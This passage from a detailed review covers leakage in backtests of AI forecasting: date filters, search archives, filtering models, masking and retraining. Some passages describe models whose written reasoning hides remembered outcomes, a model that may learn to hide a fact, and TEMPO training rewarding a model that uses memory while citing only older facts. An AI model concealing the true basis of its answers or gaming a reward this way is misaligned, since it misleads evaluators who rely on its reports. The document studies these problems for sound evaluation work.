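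The paper does not report how many questions this affects, but it is probably a minority, because half the deadlines fall within 62 days of July 1. A model would also need the approximate date of the test. The two OpenAI models had it because Wang and colleagues ran them in Codex, a coding program that includes the current date in the prompt. The date does not seem to have helped them much. Without search, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.0 on the Brier Index and GPT-6 Astra scored 54.3. Dropping every question with a deadline after mid-September would remove the doubt.

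## Keeping later information out of search results

Even with well-chosen questions, a backtest can leak if the system can search the web. Most evaluators have relied on date filters to prevent this.

### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, announced a forecasting system built on GPT-4o and described it as superhuman. In *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, Phan, Khoja and colleagues compared the system with the crowd forecast on 177 resolved Metaculus questions. The system was right 87.7 percent of the time and the crowd 87.0 percent. The system searched the web for news, supposedly using only information from before each question opened.

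Other researchers disputed the result within days. Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of AI forecasting, ran the system on 324 newer questions, where it scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141. Critics suspected that leakage explained much of the original result. GPT-4o had information about some events after its stated cutoff, and a date filter can let through older pages that were edited later.

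The dispute also prompted a warning that the ranking of search results can leak later information, even if every page is old and unedited. The search engine ranks pages using links and other signals that have built up since the date being tested. Suppose the task in a backtest is to predict, as of March 1, 2023, whether a large US bank will fail that month. A search for February articles on bank risk could now put one about Silicon Valley Bank at the top, because many people linked to it after the bank collapsed on March 10. Someone searching on March 1 might never have found it.

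### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often date filters fail, using 393 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2021 and 2025. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question, and the researchers ran them on Google and DuckDuckGo with the date filter set to the day the question opened. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 questions. The researchers collected more than 73,000 pages in all, roughly 100 per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo.

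OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then read each page together with the question and its answer and rated the leakage from 0 to 4. A page scored 0 if it had no later information that mattered to the question. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at each score or higher.

| Score | Meaning | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Later information on the topic that would not change a forecast | 98.5% | 98.2% |
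| 2 | A weak hint about the answer | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained later information, though much of it was harmless. The per-question figures are higher partly because each question had about 100 pages, any of which could leak later information. A system that reads only ten pages per question would come across fewer revealing ones.

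The ratings are reasonably reliable. On 134 pages that two people also rated, the model gave the same score 76 percent of the time, counting 0 and 1 as equal, and most disagreements were between neighboring scores.

Leakage was higher for older forecast dates. For questions that opened in 2021, 46 percent of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 27 percent for questions from 2025. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that older pages have had more time to change. If so, a backtest that relies on a date filter will leak more the later someone runs it.

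They also tested how much the leaks improve forecasts by giving gpt-oss-120b different subsets of the pages Google returned for 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's cutoff.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Score 0, with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
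| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Fewer than five strongly leaking pages cut the Brier score by more than half. The model's forecasts were slightly less accurate when it saw only pages that revealed the answer than when it also saw pages with a leakage score of 3. El Lahib and colleagues think the extra pages kept the model from overreacting to a single snippet it had misread.

These scores exaggerate the inflation in a typical backtest. The researchers chose the 93 questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer, and they showed the model the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally appear with them. If 41 percent of questions leaked this badly and the rest not at all, the average inflation would be about 0.055, which is still large.

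The clean pages hardly helped. The model used may be the reason, since newer models have gained from clean search results in later tests.

### How an old page comes to contain new facts

El Lahib and colleagues identified four ways in which later information gets past a date filter.

The simplest way for later information to get past a date filter is for someone to update an old page. One question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filter returned a database of missile launches that first went online in 2017, but its owners had kept adding to it, so it covered launches through 2023.

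Pages of market prices have the same problem. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a Yahoo Finance page whose address and indexed date stay the same while its price table grows. They asked GPT-5.4 where Japan's Nikkei 225 share index would close on January 23, 2026, and let it search the web without restrictions. The search result's preview text showed the closing value, so the model gave the exact figure without opening the page.

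In other cases, the article is unchanged but the page around it contains later information. For the same missile question, the filter returned a 2016 article with nothing newer in its text, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

The date on a page can also be wrong. One question from November 2021 was whether another country would join NATO before 2024. One page was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A second check of the page's own date would not have caught this.

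A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. One question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024. The search results included a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that mentioned no war, so a model could reasonably infer that there had been none. Such omissions never scored above 3 in the audit, because even a thorough page can leave something out.

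### Comparing filtered results with the originals

El Lahib and colleagues had no record of what a search would have returned on the forecast date. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) created such a record in *ForecastGym*. Starting on September 14, 2026, they saved the results of four commercial search services for 150 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market.

After the outcomes were known, they reran two of the original queries for each of 60 questions, with and without a date filter. A language model that knew the outcomes marked every result containing later information and counted the questions for which these results practically revealed the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model released before the questions opened, then made forecasts from the filtered results and from the saved ones.

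| Search service | Answers revealed, no filter | Answers revealed, with filter | Leaking results, no filter | Leaking results, with filter | Brier score, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 31% | 27% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 42% | 18% | 0.137 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 32% | 17% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | No usable filter | 37% | No usable filter | Not tested |

The saved Tavily results serve as a control, since nobody could have known the outcomes when Tavily returned them. The language model still marked 3 percent of them as leaking and counted 10 percent of the questions as revealed. Most of these cases involved something already public, such as a review score that had passed the question's threshold before the forecast date. Others were mistakes, such as taking an article about an earlier game for a report on the one in question. The figures in the table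 are probably somewhat too high, but false alarms at this rate cannot explain figures of 43 and 92 percent.

The 92 percent applies only to Exa. Its filter removed every page that Exa dated after the forecast date but kept pages without a date, which made up 61 percent of its results. Serper, which supplies Google's results, still returned some pages dated after the forecast date. Tavily gives no dates, so nobody can check its filter. Parallel can only exclude pages from before a chosen date, but a backtest needs to exclude later ones.

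With the saved results, Gemini scored 0.224. It scored much better with the filtered results from Tavily and Exa, while the difference for Serper was not statistically significant. In the full experiment on saved results, Gemini's last forecast for each question scored 0.218, worse than the market's 0.176. A backtest using Exa's date filter would therefore have made Gemini look far better than the market.

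Of the 60 questions, 44 were about sports or culture, and many of the leaks were final scores. Questions on other subjects may leak less often, because their answers appear on fewer pages within hours.

A stricter filter would not solve the problem. Only 37 percent of the documents in the ForecastGym collection have a publication date, so a filter that rejected undated pages would discard most of the evidence. Of the dated documents, 6.7 percent had a date later than the day Tao and colleagues retrieved them. Most of these were previews that carried the date of an upcoming event, and websites often replace such previews with the result.

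### Screening results with a second model

An evaluator can search the live web but have another language model check each result before the forecaster receives it. OracleProto, the backtest framework by Ma and colleagues, adds such a check to Tavily's date filter. The checking model receives each result's title, text, address and date, along with the last permitted day, but not the question or the answer. It must reject any result that mentions an event after that day, even one that is only planned or predicted, and it must also reject doubtful cases.

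Ma and colleagues tested four forecasting models on 300 questions, using stored search results so that every condition used the same material. On a scale where 100 means every answer is correct, the models scored 41 to 45 without search, 72 to 73 with the date filter alone, and 56 to 61 with the check added. The check lowered every model's score by at least 12.7 points, more than the 11 points separating the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark, so a reader who didn't know which filter an evaluator had used could easily mistake the effect of leakage for better forecasting.

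Leakage does not account for the whole drop, because the check also removed legitimate evidence. It kept only 40 to 43 percent of the results. In one case in the main benchmark, it rejected a page from September 2025 as too late for a forecast date in April 2026.

To measure what still got through, Ma and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol examine 10,000 results that had passed the check in their main benchmark. It flagged 137 of them (1.37 percent) as containing later facts. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the model had not flagged. The rate per question is higher than the rate per result. If a forecaster receives eight results for a question and the leaks are spread evenly, about one question in ten will include a leak.

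The check also cannot correct a wrong resolution date. For a question about a race in Monaco, Ma and colleagues allowed material up to and including the day a report of the race appeared, so the outcome was already public.

AIA Forecaster, a system that combines repeated web searches with a supervising model, has a similar published figure. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) backtested it on ForecastBench questions and estimated a leak rate of 1.65 percent. According to Ma and colleagues, AIA Forecaster's leakage check runs after the forecasts are complete. Such a check can estimate leakage but can't prevent leaked pages from influencing the forecasts. The two rates are not directly comparable because the projects used different search tools and different definitions of a leak.

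### When the filter knows the answer

In Agentic Time Machine, Chai and colleagues give the filtering model the question and the correct answer along with each search result or page. The model blocks anything dated after the forecast date and anything that directly states or strongly implies the answer.

On 61 questions from FutureX's archive, the filter lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100, compared with unrestricted search. To check its accuracy, Chai and colleagues labeled 150 search outputs and 150 page visits by hand, without looking at the filter's decisions.

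| | Leaks blocked | Leaks missed | Safe items blocked | Safe items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search outputs | 24 | 2 | 4 | 120 |
| Page visits | 41 | 0 | 14 | 95 |

Two of the 122 search outputs that passed the filter (1.6 percent) were leaks. In one case, the question was which film would lead the US weekly box office chart in March 2026. A result with a publication date of April 2019 listed the top films of the previous weekend, starting with *Hoppers*, the correct answer. The filter missed both the later date in the text and the fact that the weekend ranking revealed the weekly one.

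The wrongly blocked pages are a more serious problem because the filter's decisions depend on the outcome. Two days before the Oscar nominations, *Variety* published an article predicting that *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture. The filter blocked it because the prediction implied the correct answer. If the film had not been nominated, the filter would probably have let the same article through. A filter like this removes accurate predictions more often than inaccurate ones, so the remaining evidence can favor the wrong answer.

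Chai and colleagues argue that it is safer for a filter to block too much than too little, since a forecaster can usually find the same information elsewhere. In the *Bugonia* example, the forecaster found other predictions and the results of earlier awards. This argument holds only if the filter doesn't block those other sources too.

Blocking a page can also hint at the answer. When the filter blocks a page, the forecaster receives a notice that access is restricted, and a capable model could learn that this notice often means the page confirms the answer. FABench avoids this by returning the same error for withheld and unavailable pages.

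Chai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between backtest scores and scores in a live FutureX round. This is encouraging for ranking systems, but it comes from 11 runs of only five methods. The correlation also does not show that the filtered scores are at the right level, because a filter could raise or lower every system's score somewhat without changing the systems' order.

### FABench's two sources

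All questions in FABench have a forecast date of July 1, 2026. Half of each set of search results comes from a stored archive, and the other half comes from live web results that pass screening.

For the web half, the system runs a Google search with a date filter, downloads the current version of each page and removes menus, advertisements and lists of related articles. It replaces Wikipedia pages with their last version from before July 1 and rejects prediction-market sites. A reviewing model then checks whether the remaining text was public by the forecast date. The model is not given the question or the answer, so a prediction like *Variety*'s can pass. If the timing is unclear, the model can search for more evidence. If it remains unclear, the system withholds the whole page.

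The forecaster never sees Google's titles, previews or dates, because Google generates them when the search is run. In runs that used only web search, the reviewer withheld 16 percent of about 300,000 pages.

To test the reviewer, Wang and colleagues had it examine 3,087 pages twice, once at its usual setting and once with more reasoning. Fourteen pages, or 0.5 percent, passed the first time but appeared to contain later information the second time. This test measures consistency more than accuracy, because the same model did both reviews and could miss the same leak twice. Unlike in the OracleProto audit, no person checked a sample.

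Comparing models' scores with the web and with the archive provides a further check on the reviewer. The archive holds about 20 million English news pages that Common Crawl saved before July 1 and 684 old versions of Wikipedia articles. None of this text can contain later information, so if the reviewer let many leaks through, models should do much better with the web. On the questions that all eight models answered, they scored only 0.92 points higher on the Brier Index with the web than with the archive, equivalent to about 0.008 on the Brier score.

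Some of that difference probably comes from useful pages that the archive lacks. The archive has little from companies and regulators, for example, and web search helped most on technology, health and culture. The archive may also contain useful pages that live search no longer finds, which would hide some leakage. The comparison therefore suggests leakage is small but does not set a firm upper limit.

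The archive also has its own search function, which ranks documents mainly by how well their words match the query. Its word statistics all come from before the forecast date, so later links and clicks cannot affect the order. The same query always returns the same results. In the web half, however, Google's ranking still determines which pages the reviewer sees.

Hindsight may also have influenced which Wikipedia articles are in the archive. Wang and colleagues chose them when they wrote the questions, based on the people, organizations and topics that the questions and their sources mention. Some of the question writers could already see the outcomes. The effect is probably small because most of the archive is news that Common Crawl collected independently of the questions.

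### Frozen pages with live rankings

FutureSearch's Bench to the Future, which Wildman, Bosse and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a frozen snapshot of web pages collected before each question resolved. When a forecaster searches, the system sends the query to live Google search, then removes every result that is not in the snapshot. The text of the remaining pages contains no later information, but their order comes from the live search. A page that became important because of the outcome can therefore move to the top, which the developers acknowledge as a possible bias. The same query can also give different results on different days.

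*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare measurement of this effect. The benchmark tests AI agents on long engineering tasks and lets them search a snapshot of the web from October 1, 2026, so that every agent has the same web. The researchers also tested how well such snapshots keep out later material.

The snapshot service returned none of 1,100 items created after its cutoff dates. In a separate check, 3 of 300 search sessions on research papers and 1 of 300 on software libraries returned material that was too new or impossible to date. A session can include many results, so the leak rate per result may be lower.

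In another check, a model used the snapshot to forecast 150 resolved Polymarket questions and did as well as the market price on the forecast date. When search results were filtered only by publication date, the model beat the market by 0.052 Brier points, so the snapshot appears to have removed most of this advantage. But matching the market doesn't prove that the test was free of leaks. All the models in ForecastGym trailed the market when they used search results saved at the time, so a small leak could raise a weaker forecaster to the market's level.

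Freezing the pages did not remove hindsight from the ranking. Cole and colleagues compared matched pairs of items and found that the snapshot's ranking slightly favored papers and software that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search did. The effect could be larger for news, where a single event can make an obscure article important, but they did not test this.

### Saving results while questions are open

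ForecastGym solves the ranking problem by saving search results. Every two days until shortly before the event, the system runs searches on each open question and stores what each search service returns. Anything a service returned on September 20 was public that day, regardless of the date on the page, and later events could not have affected its ranking. Once the outcome is known, researchers can give the saved results to any model that did not learn the outcome in training.

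The first collection contains about 131,000 results and cost roughly $130 in search fees. Before showing the results to a forecaster, the system removes duplicates and any items that display the market price or are dated after the day of collection.

The main drawback is that forecasters cannot choose their own searches. A language model plans up to four queries per question on each collection day, plus up to two more for a service whose results leave gaps. If the model overlooks something important, nobody can search for it later. Tao and colleagues examined the forecasts that trailed the market most and attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. In many of these cases, another search service had found the missing fact or the planned queries had not covered it.

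Changing the search service also moved Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the scores of the four main models differed by at most 0.027 when they used the same search results. Like Prophet Arena, ForecastGym measures how well models use the evidence they are given, but not how well they would search for it themselves.

Evaluators must also start collecting before they know which questions they will need. FABench's archive is more flexible because Common Crawl saves news continuously, so researchers can build a test for any past date the archive covers.

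### What each method leaves open

The leak rates in the table count different things, so they can't be used to compare the methods precisely. They also don't measure whether later events influenced the order of search results, because checking individual pages can't detect that. Of these methods, only FABench's archive and ForecastGym prevent this influence.

| Method | Later information that still gets through | Hindsight in ranking | Other weaknesses |
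|---|---|---|---|
| Date filter alone | Answers revealed for 41 to 92 percent of questions | Yes | Many pages have no date or a wrong one |
| AIA Forecaster | Estimated leak rate of 1.65 percent | Yes | The check comes after the forecast |
| OracleProto | 1.37 percent of results | Yes | More than half of the results are lost, including legitimate ones |
| Agentic Time Machine | 2 of 122 search outputs and none of 95 pages | Yes | What the filter removes depends on the answer |
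| FABench, screened web | 0.5 percent of pages, by the reviewer's own second check | Yes | The reviewer may repeat its mistakes |
| FABench, archive | None in the stored text | No | Few sources besides news, and Wikipedia articles chosen later |
| Bench to the Future | None in pages saved before the forecast date | Yes | Pages must be collected in advance |
| OWE-Bench snapshot | 4 of 600 search sessions, including undatable material | Yes, about as much as in live search | Ranking tested only on papers and software |
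| ForecastGym | None, because results are saved at the time | No | Fixed queries, and results must be collected in advance |

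## Can a model be made to ignore what it already knows?

Filtering later information out of search results doesn't remove what a model learned in training. To backtest models on events from before their training cutoff, researchers have told them to ignore later events, masked names and dates in the text they supply, checked the models' reasoning for later facts, and trained new models only on old text.

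### Telling the model to forget

The easiest method is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore what it knows. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this in their GDP test, telling GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 when it forecast whether growth would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right for 97.6 percent of the quarters before the imposed date and 98.0 percent of those after it, so the instruction seems to have had no effect.

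Instructions work better when a question asks directly about a later fact. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. They used three kinds of questions:

| Kind of question | Example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that has changed | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
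| A word whose meaning has changed | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| A consequence of a later event | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

In 2018, people expected the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020. If a model is asked when they will take place, as if it were 2018, and answers 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic, even though the question does not mention it. Many forecasting questions are like this one, because their outcomes depend on later events that the question does not name.

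Better prompt wording helps somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the imposed date and then recall a few relevant facts with their years before answering. On questions about consequences, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5 to 66.4 percent. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered the share to 25.1 percent, perhaps because the model brought up later events as it reasoned. These figures come from a selected subset of the questions, so they are not comparable with the 19.2 percent.

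Asai and colleagues also imposed a date up to nine years before each of 900 historical events and asked Llama 3.3 70B whether the event had ever happened. Even with the best prompt, the model failed to deny the event in about 10 percent of cases.

A model can also give the right answer for an earlier date without having later information removed. Even if its training data shows that the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021, it can infer that someone in 2018 would have expected them in 2020. Estimating the probability that person would have given to an uncertain event is much harder.

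### Forecasts under an instruction to forget

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues directly tested the probabilities that models assign. They gave nine models about 470 resolved Metaculus questions under four conditions: with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and with or without a request to reason step by step. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on questions that resolved before and after their real knowledge cutoffs.

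The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91 percent of the gap on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models remember elections and wars better because those events get more coverage.

They also checked whether the later questions were simply harder. Early forecasts by Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so people found the two about equally difficult.

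Even so, leakage may not explain all of the remaining gap. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would be forecasting from January 2023. The earlier questions resolved within about 15 months of that date, but the later ones resolved at least two years after it. Such a model could therefore do worse on the later set just because its information was older. The Metaculus users could read current news, so they did not have this disadvantage.

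A second comparison avoids this problem by giving two models the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Brier score, last quarter of 2024 | Brier score on questions after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | January 2025 | 0.136 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 |

Li and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek did better on the 2024 questions because it had learned the outcomes. The last column suggests that it was not simply the better forecaster. But DeepSeek's training data also covered about four more months of ordinary news. It could have learned the latest polls before an election, or the state of a negotiation, without learning how either ended. So the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from remembered outcomes.

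However, it does suggest that the instruction did not fully work. A model that followed the instruction would have used nothing from 2023 or 2024, so the difference in cutoffs would not have mattered.

### Clean reasoning with leaked knowledge

Sometimes the leak is obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1 and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified, although those votes took place after the imposed date.

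When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' written reasoning for later facts, it found none in about 98 percent of answers. Its judgments matched those of human raters in 94 percent of a small sample. But the models still did better on the earlier questions, so the absence of later facts in a model's written reasoning is not good evidence that they didn't influence its forecast.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. In its reasoning, it suggested a starting point of 10 to 20 percent, based on past wars, but its forecast was 4 percent. There was no ceasefire. Memory of the outcome could have lowered the forecast, but a forecaster who didn't know the outcome might also have had good reasons to go below the historical rate.

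Results for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem contradictory. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71 percent of the questions about consequences, compared with 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. But Li and colleagues found a larger gap between earlier and later questions for reasoning models (0.086) than for other models (0.064).

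The second finding is weaker, because it rests on three reasoning models and six others, and those six include two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which also reason before they answer. Both findings could still be correct, because reasoning may help a model work out what people believed in 2018 without preventing its memory from influencing the probabilities it gives.

A poor score from a model told to ignore what it knows would not prove that it had forgotten anything either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the model might be imitating a worse forecaster, or might overcorrect for what it knows and score worse than it would have without the knowledge. They make a similar objection to further training meant to make a model forget. Unless researchers can examine what the training removed, they cannot tell whether the model has forgotten a fact or learned to hide it.

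### Hiding names and dates

Finance researchers often remove names and dates from a document before giving it to a model, so that the model cannot connect the text with what happened later.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried to keep GPT-3.5 from using what it already knew about companies by removing identifying words from news headlines. They asked the model whether each headline was good or bad for a company's share price, then simulated buying after good news and selling after bad. A program replaced the company's name, along with products and services that Google's public database linked to it, with "Blahblahblah". The program missed some identifying words. In a headline about a delayed Xbox game, it removed "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left the game's title, *Halo Infinite*, which is enough to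 identify the company.

For headlines from the model's training period, the disguised versions unexpectedly produced higher returns than the originals. Glasserman and Lin think that general knowledge of a company can distract a model from a headline's content. For example, a model that has learned that Google did well in 2019 might treat a routine notice of its earnings date as good news. For headlines from after that period, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so much of the distraction probably came from knowledge of later events, another case in which leaked information can make a result worse.

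Longer documents are harder to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a language model to mask names, numbers, places and dates in the opening statements from companies' earnings calls. One statement from the furniture company Ethan Allen still mentioned a large order, political events that had affected the company, a change in tax law and a network of design centers. GPT-4o correctly named the company, the quarter and the year.

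It also identified every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and over 85 percent of the calls from each of seven large technology companies. For Apple's calls, it gave the correct quarter and year 93.2 percent of the time. The rates are probably lower for less famous companies.

Masking can work well on other material. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI stock trading, reports a test in which ten leading models tried to identify 200 masked combinations of a stock and a date. The best model included the correct stock among its five guesses 10.2 percent of the time. No model got both the stock and the approximate date right in more than 1.5 percent of cases, which is close to chance. Market data probably contain fewer distinctive details than an executive's account of the quarter.

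But masking can fail even when the model cannot name the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues note that a model can still use what it remembers about an industry or the wider economy. For example, a masked statement about closed stores and staff working from home would suggest 2020, and the model could then draw on its knowledge of how retailers did that year.

### What the disguise removes

Hiding details also removes information that a forecaster could legitimately use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company laying off 10,000 people. This suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but may be a sign of careful cost control at a profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements say that an unnamed firm will lay off an unknown number of employees.

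To measure the loss, Wu and colleagues used earnings calls from after the model's cutoff, where there should have been no remembered outcomes to remove. They had GPT-4o-mini estimate the chance that each company's credit rating would fall within a year, using the original transcript and two masked versions. The original produced better predictions than either masked version. When a statistical model used both kinds of estimate, the masked ones added no significant information.

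They describe the loss with a simple equation:

A = ρR + u

Here R and A are the estimates from the original and masked text, each rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is ρ, and u is the distortion that masking adds. If the masked text contains nothing useful that the original lacks, A explains ρ² times as much of the variation in outcomes as R does. With a correlation of 0.8, A would explain 64 percent as much as R.

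Company names, people's names and numbers mattered more than places. Wu and colleagues also had the model quote the passage behind each of ten judgments about a company's credit risk. About 40 percent of the loss occurred because masking removed evidence or led the model to cite a different passage, and the rest occurred because the model interpreted the same passage differently.

A drop in accuracy after masking is therefore hard to interpret. Masking may have removed leakage, but Wu and colleagues found a drop even where there was probably no leakage to remove.

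In an earlier version of their paper, Lopez-Lira and colleagues had a model restate each headline as a general economic argument, then masked whatever could still identify the company. Forecasts of whether the share price would rise or fall were right between 50.6 and 57.9 percent of the time. The rewriting made the headlines harder to recognize, but the model may still have been able to use its memory.

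Masking is of little use for most questions about world events. Hiding the country and the candidates in a question about an election would also hide most of the information a forecaster needs.

### Checking each claim in the explanation

TimeSPEC, a system from *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, keeps the names but checks the evidence. It works in five steps:

1. The model searches with a date filter and writes a forecast with a list of supporting facts.
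2. A checking model splits the explanation into separate claims and finds out when each became public.
3. If any claim dates from after the forecast date, the forecaster searches again and writes a new explanation.
4. The checking model examines the new claims.
5. The forecaster makes a final forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

The paper also introduces a measure of how much leaked claims influence a forecast:

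Leakage = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

Here ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i became public after the forecast date and 0 otherwise. The claim's influence, φᵢ, is its Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The system estimates φᵢ by having the model make forecasts from many subsets of the claims and averaging how much the forecast's score changes when claim i is added.

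One question, set as of September 1, 2018, was whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla. The model made seven claims. Three described events in August, including the tweet. Another three concerned a settlement with the US financial regulator, which the model dated to August although it took place on September 29. The last was that Musk was fined $20 million, which answered the question. The four leaked claims accounted for 46 percent of the total influence.

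The researchers tested TimeSPEC and three simpler methods on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs. The table shows the leakage measure, followed by the Brier score.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Instruction and claim check | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
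| Instruction and filtered search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

TimeSPEC removed most of the leaked claims that came with search, but the Brier scores changed much less. The leaked claims may not have mattered much, or the models may have kept using the same knowledge without stating it. The leakage measure cannot distinguish between these explanations because it covers only what a model writes down.

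The final step does not solve this problem, because it restricts the text in the prompt but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The paper acknowledges that TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

A stock-ranking example shows how knowledge could get past the check. The task was to rank five healthcare companies by their returns over the six months from December 1, 2019. One was Moderna, whose shares soared during the pandemic because of its vaccine. The ranking score runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

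| Method | Leakage measure | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 55.7% | 1.00 |
| Instruction and claim check | 30.5% | 0.95 |
| TimeSPEC | 0% | 0.85 |

TimeSPEC still ranked Moderna first, citing the company's recovery in 2019. An analyst at the time could have made the same argument. But a model trained on data about the vaccine could also pick out favorable facts from 2019, and every claim would pass the check.

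Removing leaked claims can also make a forecast less accurate than one made using only the information available at the time. In June 2019, a week before the basketball player Kevin Durant agreed to a new contract, the league's salary rules already implied a maximum of about $39.9 million a year for a player with his experience. Durant got about $41.1 million. TimeSPEC estimated $29.5 million, and the paper treats the error as a consequence of forecasting without leaked information. But a forecaster who knew the salary rules and expected a star to get the maximum would have been much closer.

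### Training the model to use valid evidence

*TEMPO*, by Zhang and Stadie, trains a model to avoid later facts so that no check is needed afterwards. For each training question, the model writes several answers, each listing its evidence with dates. A second model checks the dates and counts the leaked claims.

If any answer in the group contains a leaked claim, the training rewards every answer only for having few leaks:

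Reward = exp(−0.5 × number of leaked claims)

An answer gets a reward of 1 with no leaks, 0.61 with one, and 0.37 with two. If no answer in the group has a leak, the training rewards accuracy instead, adjusted for the quality of the evidence and reasoning. A model therefore cannot make up for a leak by being more accurate.

Zhang and Stadie trained two Qwen models on three tasks: ranking stocks, predicting athletes' salaries and predicting court decisions. As a reference, they tested the original models on events from after both cutoffs. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

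| Model and task | Leaked claims, before and after training | Score, before and after training | Untrained model on later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, stocks | 5.4%, 2.5% | 0.584, 0.625 | 0.476 |
| Qwen3-30B, salaries | 8.1%, 3.7% | 0.607, 0.658 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-30B, court decisions | 2.2%, 0.7% | 0.757, 0.804 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, stocks | 12.7%, 2.4% | 0.690, 0.630 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, salaries | 11.9%, 1.7% | 0.558, 0.631 | 0.549 |
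| Qwen3.5-35B, court decisions | 2.1%, 0.6% | 0.675, 0.741 | 0.647 |

They take the trained models' lead over the last column to confirm that these models make genuine predictions from valid evidence. For stocks, this is doubtful. The untrained models did no better than chance on later events, while the trained models did clearly better than chance on the six months around the start of the pandemic. Training may have improved their skill, but they may also have used what they remembered about the pandemic without citing it. Testing the trained models on the later events would help distinguish these explanations.

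Under this reward, the model may well use its memory without revealing it. During training, it answers questions whose outcomes it may remember. If it uses a remembered outcome but cites only older facts, it gets the full reward for accuracy and no penalty for leakage.

The stock test also breaks the basic rule for splitting data by time. Its training questions cover July 2020 to June 2024, but the test covers December 2019 to June 2020. The training itself therefore gave the model information about returns from after the test period.

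Finally, TEMPO requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6. Even when researchers have the weights, the retrained model may forecast differently from the one they wanted to evaluate.

### Models trained only on old text

The surest way to keep a model from knowing an outcome is to leave the outcome out of its training data. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) built a separate model for each year from 2011 to 2022. They reconstructed Wikipedia as it stood on December 31 of each year and combined it with dated news articles, always using 40 percent Wikipedia and 60 percent news. All the models were the same size, so they differed mainly in the information they had learned.

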